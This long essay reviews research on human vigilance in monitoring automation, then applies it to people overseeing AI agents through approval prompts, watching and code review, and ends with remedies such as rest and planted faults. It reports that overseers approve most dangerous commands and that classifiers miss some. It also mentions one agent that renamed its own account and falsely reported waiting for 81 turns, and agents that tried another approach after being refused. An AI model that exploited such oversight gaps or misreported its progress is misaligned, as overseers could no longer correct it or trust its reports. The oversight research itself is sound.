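When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Reliable automation therefore seems to impair detection mainly when people have other tasks. "Complacency" may be an unfair name for this. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because a computer would watch the gauges, though they had also warned that it wasn't completely reliable. Participants who looked at the gauges less often may have been following the first instruction.

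A computer that misses one malfunction in eight is also far less reliable than the systems that worried Bainbridge. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still be a problem at 99% reliability or more, but they did not test this.

Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real automation in 1996 by giving people a single failure to detect, either early or late in a session. People were less likely to detect a late failure. This could reflect a vigilance decrement, but it could also reflect growing complacency, because a late failure follows a longer run of correct operation.

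### Pilots making altitude callouts

Airlines usually assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. The monitoring pilot has to make a callout as the aircraft climbs or descends to each assigned altitude. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed 16 Boeing 747 pilots doing this in a full-motion simulator.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), but they did not miss significantly more as a flight segment went on. This is weak evidence against a vigilance decrement because the segments averaged only 16.5 minutes. Each point in the comparison also had only about 47 callouts, so chance could easily have hidden a decline in detection of 10 or 15 percentage points.

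Doing other tasks made a much larger difference. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or using the aircraft's equipment. The 42% figure comes from just 26 callouts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds had wandered from the flight 36% of the time overall, 43% when they were only monitoring and 10% when they were busy with something else. So the other tasks that made pilots miss callouts also kept their minds on the flight.

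The relation between wandering thoughts and missed callouts depended on the phase of flight. Assigned altitudes follow one another with little pause during the arrival, but pilots have gaps during the approach to the airport while they wait for instructions from air traffic control.

| Pilot's thoughts when next asked | Callouts made during arrival | Callouts made during approach |
|---|---|---|
| On the flight | 91% | 70% |
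| On something else | 68% | 92% |

Casner and Schooler think pilots saved their daydreaming for the gaps when they had any. This is plausible, but pilots were asked the question up to two minutes after the callout, so their answers don't show what they were thinking about when the callout was due. The 92% also comes from only 13 callouts.

The pilots' minds wandered roughly as often when the other pilot flew by hand as when the automation flew. This suggests that trust in reliable automation wasn't the main cause, since a colleague flying by hand is more likely to make a mistake and should have received more attention. Being responsible for the flying did seem to matter. With the automation on, pilots reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time in the flying role and 41% in the monitoring role, although both roles left them similar amounts of time to monitor.

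This experiment shows that experienced people can monitor poorly within a quarter of an hour, long before fatigue from a shift could be responsible. It doesn't show how well pilots detect rare failures, because altitude callouts are a routine, predictable duty.

### Hazards in automated driving

Some automated cars steer and control their own speed but still need a driver to watch for dangers they can't detect. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had participants watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Over the drive, participants' detection rate fell steeply and their responses slowed. They rated the task as demanding and stressful. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start.

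The same group ran a follow-up in which 60 young drivers travelled along a foggy road. Stopped cars appeared at intersections every two or four seconds and stayed in view for about a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did. Detection fell by as much as 21% over the 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers also detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster or when they couldn't predict which side the next one would be on.

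The researchers saw this as evidence that monitoring overloads drivers and drains their mental resources. But false alarms fell too, which suggests that drivers also became more cautious about reporting a hazard. Hazards were nearly twice as common in the practice drive as in the main one, so some of the decline may reflect drivers learning how rare hazards were, as in Craig's account of the vigilance decrement.

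Of these experiments, the driving studies come closest to isolating the effect of time on task. Participants had no other job, and the car never detected the hazards for them, so no record of success could have made them complacent. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee says the research "clearly shows" that drivers aren't staying alert and that the problem gets worse with time.

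That describes the simulator fairly, but it may not apply as well to ordinary roads. Drivers in the follow-up met either 48 or 96 hazards an hour, whereas someone in a real automated car might go weeks without one. Real hazards also tend to stay in view longer than a third of a second. Real drivers could do worse than those in the simulator because hazards are rarer, or better because they have more time to look.

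According to Visual Expert, a human factors website, studies almost always find that people supervising an automated car respond more slowly the longer it has been driving itself. On a real road, that slowing could come from complacency as well as from long periods of monitoring, and drivers can also find other things to do.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

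The crash fits the pattern in the gauge experiment, in which people who had something else to attend to neglected a system that usually worked. It isn't evidence that the operator was tired or that a long watch had reduced her attention, because someone looking at a phone can miss a pedestrian in the first minute of a drive. A single crash also can't show how often operators looked away without consequence or how often they prevented a collision.

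### When worse monitoring matters most

It is tempting to conclude that human oversight matters most in the jobs where people monitor worst, but that depends on more than how well they monitor. For each action an automated system takes, the value of having a monitor is:

fault rate × harm per fault × chance that the monitor catches what nothing else would

A fault counts as caught here only if the operator corrects it in time. An operator who notices half of all faults and corrects 60% of those in time catches 30% of all faults.

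Suppose a company replaces an unreliable system with a much better one. Faults become so rare that the worker monitoring the system notices only 50% of them, down from 80%. For simplicity, assume that all faults are equally harmful, that she corrects every fault she notices, and that nothing else catches the ones she misses.

| Per 10,000 actions | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 5% | 0.1% |
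| Faults | 500 | 10 |
| Share caught by the monitor | 80% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 400 | 5 |
| Faults undetected | 100 | 5 |

The monitor has become much worse at detecting faults, yet the number of undetected faults has fallen by 95%. The new system would be more dangerous overall only if its undetected faults did more than 20 times as much harm on average. The monitor is also less useful than before, because she now catches five faults instead of 400. She would be as useful as she was with the old system only if the faults she catches were 80 times as harmful on average.

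Fatigue can do less harm with the new system even if it lowers the hit rate more. Suppose a long shift lowers the hit rate from 80% to 70% with the old system, and from 50% to 20% with the new one. The drop is three times as large when faults are rare, which is clear asymmetric degradation. But fatigue causes 50 extra misses per 10,000 actions with the old system and only three with the new one. It therefore does more harm with the new system only if each missed fault there is more than about 17 times as harmful as one with the old system.

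That is possible in an aircraft or a chemical plant, where a rare failure can kill many people. Bainbridge's arguments also suggest why the remaining faults might be worse than average: they may come from the situations that designers found hardest to automate, or stay hidden until the process is out of control. But faults aren't more harmful just because they are rare, so each system needs its own estimate of harm.

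The number of undetected faults also depends on the number of actions. Automation can make an action so easy that people use it far more often, as may happen with AI agents. If the company in the example used the new system for 200,000 actions instead of 10,000, it would again have 100 undetected faults.

Other safeguards can reduce the value of a human monitor. If an alarm would have caught four of the five faults she catches, she adds only one detection. She is more useful if she notices the kinds of fault the alarm misses.

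In some of the most dangerous systems, a human monitor may add almost nothing because people can't act in time. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do for failures that unfold within a few seconds, such as those in some nuclear reactors. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Whether the operator is tired makes little difference in such a case, even though the potential harm is enormous.

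Monitoring can also do harm that the formula leaves out. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

The fault rate is often hard to know, because a company's records may include only the faults that someone caught. If the person monitoring the new system reports five faults, she may have caught half of ten or a tenth of fifty.

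## Does the pattern apply to people who oversee AI systems?

People who supervise AI agents let through many actions and results that they should have stopped. In a large experiment by the AI company Anthropic, they did so more often after answering many harmless requests. Fatigue may be part of the reason, but people were already missing most dangerous commands early in a session.

### Watching, approving and reviewing

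An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. People can oversee one in at least three ways.

| | Watching an agent run | Approving its actions one by one | Reviewing its finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the person respond? | Only if something looks wrong | Yes, at every request | Yes, for each piece of work |
| Who sets the pace? | The agent | The agent asks, then waits | The person, within any deadline |
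| How long does the evidence last? | It may scroll past, though a log often remains | Until the person answers | As long as the person needs it |
| Closest parallel | A night watch in a control room | A checklist | Reading mammograms |

Approving permission requests is only partly like running a checklist. A pilot can read on the checklist that a switch should be set to "IN", whereas a person reviewing a permission request usually sees a command and has to work out whether it is safe.

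Overseers of agents usually have other work too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person supervising an agent is often also its user, with her own goal to pursue. Her position is similar to that of the participants in Parasuraman's gauge experiment, who missed failures mainly when they had other tasks. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, because they had to manage and check the AI's answers as well as read the code.

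### Watching an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, while those with 750 did it more than 40% of the time.

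More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions of experience. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, so users who approve actions automatically may still be overseeing the agent.

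That is a reasonable reading, but interruptions are a rough measure of attention. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many faults users failed to interrupt. People still using a product after 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

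Most turns are too short for a vigilance decrement, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which is long enough for the kind of decline Norman Mackworth found. Users don't have to watch for all that time, though, and someone who isn't watching will miss a fault even when well rested. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while their agent worked.

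A person overseeing an AI agent may have more time to notice a mistake than Mackworth's observers had to notice a double jump. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure.

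In another published run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor could have looked away for several minutes and still caught the problem.

These results are limited as evidence about human oversight because an AI model did the annotation, and nobody tested whether people would have noticed the same evidence. Some actions also leave no time for a second look. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appear irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight of these.

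### What a high approval rate means

Approval fatigue means approving repeated requests from an AI agent with less and less attention to their content. The usual evidence is that people approve almost every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

In signal detection terms, rejecting a dangerous action is a hit and rejecting a harmless one is a false alarm. The approval rate doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two people each approve 970. One reads every request and rejects nine dangerous actions and 21 harmless ones, a hit rate of 90%. The other rejects 30 requests at random, which gives an expected hit rate of 3%.

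Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click without reading. It points out that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. This shows that people will push back when asked a different kind of question, but not that they should reject more commands. A plan can be unsuitable for many reasons unrelated to danger, whereas users usually have no reason to object to a harmless command.

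The evidence of careless approval is more direct, though much of it is self-reported. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tests a different way of asking for consent, only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. One interviewee kept refusing an agent's requests, only to see it try another approach. A person in that position might stop refusing because it seems pointless, not because they are tired.

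Some people approve actions they don't understand because the prompt contains too little information, a problem that more sleep would not fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative, as when it showed a short command to run a script but not what the script would do.

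### A dangerous command among harmless ones

The best evidence that approvals get worse during a session comes from Anthropic's controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

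Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts.

This looks like a vigilance decrement in a task that required an answer every time. If testers could recognise danger equally well throughout and only became more reluctant to reject commands, their criterion (c) must have risen by about 0.7, nearly three times the shift among Norwegian radiologists between the 10th and 300th case in a batch. If their attention lapsed instead, they must have been paying attention to the prompts about 70% less often late in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, which we would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

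The decline has several possible causes besides fatigue:

- By the 50th prompt, testers had seen a long run of harmless commands and had good reason to expect another, as in Craig's account of probability matching.
- The comparison is between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.
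- Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, so the 5% figure could be imprecise.

The decline, whatever its cause, accounts for a small part of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on and 95% later, so most of the failures would remain even if people performed as well all day as they did at the start. The same is true of hand-washing in hospitals.

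Real developers might do better because they have their own files to lose, or worse because nobody is evaluating them and they may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the comparison. It published the results in August 2026 to support making auto mode, a classifier that replaces most permission prompts, the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans.

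Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), and its performance stayed level as sessions got longer. People stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed. If human and automated misses were unrelated, people should have stopped about 16, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using both safeguards would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

Asking a person for approval helped very little here, but the people were mostly inattentive. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Automated review can also fail in situations the experiment didn't cover. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous escalations when the instructions were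 deliberately ambiguous.

### Reviewing finished work

People reviewing finished work can usually set their own pace, which seemed to protect mammogram readers and baggage screeners. A tight deadline can remove that protection. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. That is less than 15 seconds per answer, compared with about a minute per woman for the English mammogram readers. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI was likely to make, or to focus on borderline grades.

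Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find faults in an agent's code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round included one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure, in an order that varied between participants. A basic automated check passed the solution with the silent defect but failed the one with the visible failure and displayed a comment explaining what was wrong. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

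In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results. Most participants did some checking, but much of it could not have revealed the defect.

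| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came about in different ways. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant, much like the radiographers who read "OUT" on the screen and carried on. Participants who left a defect in place rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, compared with 10.8 for those who fixed the defect, although part of that difference must be time spent making the repair.

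This experiment did not test fatigue, and its results don't look like a decline with time on task. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. By then they had seen their first-round results and learned more about the task, so any effect of tiredness was smaller than the benefit of feedback and practice. Defects were also common, with two in three solutions faulty, so a participant who assumed that the agent was usually right would soon have found out that it wasn't.

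The results suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they did one correct task in between, they fixed one of 11. The overall results imply one more success than these counts include. Food-safety inspectors likewise cited more violations after visiting a place that had done badly.

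If the effect is real, one success was enough to make people less suspicious. Tiredness probably doesn't explain it, because a single short task shouldn't exhaust anyone. Growing trust, similar to automation complacency, is more plausible. But only six people had a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the task orders, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

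Reviewers often rely on signs of quality that are quick to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu on experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail in the situation that the silent defects imitated, and would fail there even if the reviewer were rested.

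### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, because using AI systems for long periods erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and say that today's agents make it worse by requiring constant approvals and producing more information than anyone can follow.

Their position paper draws on other people's research, and little of the evidence they give for this decline measures fatigue. They cite studies of lost skills, weaker critical thinking and excessive reliance on AI, as well as developers' accounts of finding supervision boring. They also list reduced vigilance among the effects of automation. These are reasons to worry about oversight, but rest won't restore skills an operator has forgotten, and someone who learned the job with an AI agent may never have had them.

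The effects of fatigue and lost skill should differ in timing. Fatigue should build up over a session or a run of short nights and improve with rest. Loss of skill should develop over months and affect the first review of the day as much as the last. The approval experiment covers only one session, so it can't test whether reviewers lose skill over months.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide a small test of the slower decline. People who often used AI agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These results fit the argument that overseers need to know the work, but give no sign that using agents had already damaged anyone's ability. The study had only 36 participants, who reported their own experience, so it could easily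 have missed a moderate effect.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues did measure fatigue. According to *When Help Hurts*, the CHI 2026 map's review of that work, 60 people did three programming tasks under different conditions, with and without AI assistance. The researchers estimated the burden of checking from signs such as failed runs, pauses and rewritten code. This burden partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next. But people with AI assistance had a lower workload overall, finished faster and wrote more correct code. The argument about overseers depends on people becoming worse at detecting the AI's errors as they tire, and the review doesn't say that this happened.

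Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its AI systems on people's approvals, careless approvals could reinforce faults in the next system. Those approvals would stay in the training data even if each overseer recovered fully overnight.

Neither Anthropic nor Dissanayake and colleagues varied both how often the AI was wrong and how long people had been checking it. An experiment could do this by showing some people one dangerous command in every 100 prompts and others one in every five, at random times, and comparing how much each group's detection rate fell over time. Researchers would also need to count rejections of harmless commands, and retest people after a break to separate fatigue from learned expectations.

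### Paying people to check

Even a person who isn't tired can have an incentive to stop checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have modelled why paying people to check an AI system costs more as its errors become rarer.

Suppose a company can't see whether a worker checks the AI's output, only whether the final result is correct. It pays her a bonus for each correct result and can't fine her for a wrong one. Checking costs her the equivalent of $1 in effort and catches 80% of errors. If she approves everything without looking, she still gets the bonus whenever the AI was right. Checking is therefore worth her while only if:

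bonus × error rate × 0.8 ≥ $1

The left side is the extra bonus she can expect from checking. When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger, and the company has to pay it for nearly every item.

| AI's error rate | Smallest sufficient bonus | Average pay per item | Harm per error that would justify the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12.25 | About $150 |
| 1% | $125 | About $125 | About $15,600 |
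| 0.1% | $1,250 | About $1,250 | About $1.6 million |

The last column rises a hundredfold at each step because the company pays ten times as much per item and prevents a tenth as many errors. Unless the remaining errors are much more harmful, accepting them will eventually be cheaper than preventing them.

The company could pay only for errors the worker finds. In this example, that would reduce her average pay to $1 per item at any error rate, although the cost of each error found would still rise tenfold at each step. Planting known errors would also help by giving her more to find.

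Fatigue would make all these contracts more expensive because each check would take more effort. If checking felt twice as hard at the end of a shift, the company would have to double the bonus. But in the model, even a fully rested person will approve without looking if the bonus is too small. People don't respond only to money. English mammogram readers kept finding cancers although fewer than one woman in 100 had the disease, and a developer who checks her own agent's code has to deal with any errors she misses.

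### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. The EU has postponed the duties for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028.

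As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to:

- monitor the system for anomalies
- stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much
- interpret its outputs
- disregard, override or reverse those outputs
- intervene in its operation

Monitoring for anomalies is close to a vigilance task, while interpreting outputs is more like inspection. The article sets no limit on how long one person may do either without a break, whereas European rules require baggage screeners to stop or change tasks after about 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such oversight frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically meet the requirements each time they make a decision.

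Warning people about overreliance is unlikely to be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that the automated check covered only basic functions, but the participants still left 61% of the silent defects unfixed.

An overseer needs more than alertness. Faas and colleagues describe a framework by Sterz and others with four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour, and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue mainly threatens overseers' control over their behaviour, and perhaps their motivation. The uninformative prompts in the file reports didn't give overseers enough knowledge to recognise a problem.

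Some oversight can happen after a system has produced its outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs in real time from developers, who look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff, who enforce rules and contracts. A developer reviewing a month of results can take a break without missing a brief signal, but she can only prevent future harm.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a company would need to know how many of the faulty actions a reviewer let through, not only that the reviewer approved every action.

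## What keeps detection of rare faults from declining?

Regular rest can keep detection nearly level through a long watch. But rested people also miss rare faults, look away at the wrong moment and trust machines that usually work. A remedy has to suit the cause of the missed faults, and most remedies take time, produce false alarms or require extra staff.

### Rest and feedback

Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tested the effect of rest breaks on US National Guard trainees. Twenty lamps in a ring lit up in turn, four a second, and the trainees pressed a button when one failed to light. Failures occurred 24 times an hour in one experiment (about once in 600 lamps) and six times an hour in another (about once in 2,400). Trainees who watched for 90 minutes without stopping detected markedly fewer failures as time went on.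 At both failure rates, those who spent ten minutes outside the booth after each of the first two half-hours detected a nearly constant share of failures throughout.

The two rests add 20 minutes to a 90-minute watch. If a control room's display must be watched continuously, someone else would need to cover the rests, which make up about 18% of the total time.

Klein and Feltmate report that feedback on their performance helped Norman Mackworth's observers too. Mackworth also found that a telephone call helped but urging people to pay attention did not. This difference is hard to interpret because, according to Shalev, the caller's message itself encouraged the observers to try harder. Detection rose sharply after the call, but waiting for it had lowered detection earlier in the watch, so some of the rise may have come from no longer having to listen for the phone.

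The benefits of feedback can last after it stops. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, review studies in which people who had trained with feedback still did better in a later session without it. They consider feedback most useful when it covers both hits and false alarms.

At work, though, often nobody knows the right answer in time to give feedback. A screening programme may not learn for years that a reader missed a cancer. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined also suggest that feedback can backfire when targets are rare, by making people more cautious.

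### Short breaks and rotation

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that people on a long watch gradually stop keeping its goal in mind, and that switching briefly to another task brings it back to mind. A diversion of a few seconds would interrupt the watch much less than a ten-minute rest.

The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes an experiment in which 84 people did a 50-minute task. One group memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond if any appeared on the screen, which happened twice. This was the only group whose performance did not decline. The other three groups had no extra task, memorised digits that never appeared, or saw the digits but ignored them.

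A larger experiment did not support the idea that brief task switches help. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people and found that sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts with and without the switches. Ariga and Lleras had only about 21 people per group, so the later result deserves more weight. More frequent interruptions may still help, even if two in 50 minutes don't. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection.

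What people do during an interruption also matters. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 521 students watch for ovals slightly farther from the centre of the screen than usual. After about three and a half minutes, the students spent 1.76 minutes on one of five activities, then resumed the task. The table gives their sensitivity as A′, where 1.0 is perfect.

| Activity | A′ just before | A′ just after |
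|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Continuing with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Only the rise after rest and the fall after continuing were statistically significant. Helton and Russell think the order supports resource theory, because activities more similar to the main task gave less relief. They also doubt that boredom explains the order, since watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory task.

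The results suggest rotating people to a different kind of work rather than to another screen. In a similar experiment with 266 students, those who watched for a letter instead of continuing with the ovals showed no better sensitivity, although their responses slowed less. Both experiments lasted only minutes, so they can't show how often a workplace should rotate its staff.

Helton and Russell think a rest may fail if people don't know when it will end, because waiting for the task to resume becomes another vigilance task. A countdown would show them when the rest ends and is easy to provide.

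Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025), in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, tested breaks on a task closer to approving an AI agent's requests. People had to press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute landscape film, some did a different task and some carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on. The group that did a different task had a significant advantage over that group, while the film group's advantage fell just short of significance.

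In a study of 45 people, participants' minds wandered more as the session went on, whether or not they had a break. The study was too small to establish which kind of break is better. Small samples are a particular problem in tasks with rare targets. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review of research on breaks, explains that these tasks measure performance less reliably because people make so few responses.

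### Planted faults and bursts of frequent targets

Unlike a break, planting known faults in the work (seeded errors) makes faults less rare. Airports do this by projecting stored images of threats onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Planted faults also make feedback possible, because someone knows the right answer.

Reducing misses may take many planted targets. When Fleck and Mitroff's participants could not correct their responses, they missed 31% of targets at 2% prevalence and 19% at 10%. Raising prevalence that much would require adding about 89 planted targets to every 1,000 ordinary items. Airports usually add far fewer, planting them in 1% to 4% of bags.

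People can still miss many rare targets when only a few extra ones are planted. In the radiology practice where Evans and colleagues planted extra cases, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. They might have missed more without the extra cases, but the study had no such comparison. The airport data also lack this comparison, so they show that projected threats are useful for measuring detection, but not that they improve it.

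An alternative is to show people short bursts of frequent targets and give them feedback on their answers. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, these bursts improved the detection of rare targets but also increased false alarms, which suggests that they mainly made people more willing to report a target.

That readiness adds more false alarms per extra detection when targets are rarer. At Fleck and Mitroff's d′ of about 3.7, a burst that lowered the criterion (c) from 1.4 to 1.0 would raise the hit rate from 67% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 0.06% to 0.22%. If 2% of items contained a target, the change would add about 26 detections and 16 false alarms per 10,000 items. If only one item in 10,000 did, it would add about 125 false alarms for each extra detection.

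Bursts of practice can take place away from the real work, so there is no danger that a planted fault will be missed and left in it. But inspectors would have to stop work to practice, and they might return to their old habits once they knew the practice was over.

### Finding only the planted kind

Planted faults may mainly teach inspectors to recognise those particular faults. Consistent practice makes familiar targets easier to find, and an inspector who sees the same 250 objects repeatedly gets a lot of this practice. If 20 items in every 1,000 contain a planted fault and one contains a real fault, about 95% of the faults she meets are planted. She could become readier to report anything that resembles the planted faults but stay as reluctant as before to report an odd shape she has never seen.

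Easy planted faults could even do harm, because people who usually find targets quickly also give up sooner when they haven't found one.

The evidence on whether practice with familiar targets helps people find new ones is indirect. Schneider and colleagues' participants did worse than beginners after their practised targets and distractors were swapped. But that is a harsher change than meeting a new fault, because they had to search for letters they had learned to ignore. Airport screeners who did well on projected images also tended to do well in covert tests, so some of the skill is general. But this compares different screeners, so it doesn't show that more practice with the images would make the same screener better at finding something new.

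Researchers could test whether planted faults train general alertness or only recognition of the planted kinds. They would plant several kinds for some months, then introduce a new kind without warning. If detection of the new kind had not improved, the planted faults would have trained only recognition. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to vary the planted faults often and make many of them hard to find.

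### Cues about when to look

Observers who knew when a fault was due wouldn't have to watch continuously, but a cue helps only if it is informative. Norman Mackworth gave some observers a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals. This had no effect on detection. In Helton and Russell's 2012 experiment, cues that carried no information about the task also failed to slow the decline.

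Cues that alert observers to actual signals work better. Hitchcock and colleagues tested such cues in a simulated air traffic control task in 2003. Detection held steady throughout the watch when the cues were always right, but declined when they were less reliable.

When a detector cues people to only some faults, they can become worse at finding the rest. Suppose an operator catches 60% of faults unaided. Her company installs a detector that cues her to 90 of every 100 faults, and she catches 95% of those. But she now watches less closely when there is no cue, so she catches only 20% of the other ten.

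| Per 100 faults | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 90 that trigger a cue | 36 | 4.5 |
| Misses among the 10 that don't | 4 | 8 |
| All misses | 40 | 12.5 |

The detector is a clear improvement if all faults are equally serious. It does more harm than good only if the faults it misses are more than about eight times as harmful as the others. That could happen if engineers built it to recognise known faults and the dangerous ones are new.

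The loss of attention in this example is assumed, but plausible. In Parasuraman's gauge experiment, participants who had a consistently reliable computer missed many of the malfunctions it did not detect.

### Giving the task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a remedy for that problem in 1996. Partway through a similar flight simulation, participants took over monitoring the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. After the computer resumed monitoring, they detected more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

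It isn't clear why ten minutes of doing the job themselves worked. It may have reminded people to look at the gauges. It also exposed them to malfunctions that the computer would normally have corrected, so it may have worked partly by giving them frequent faults to detect.

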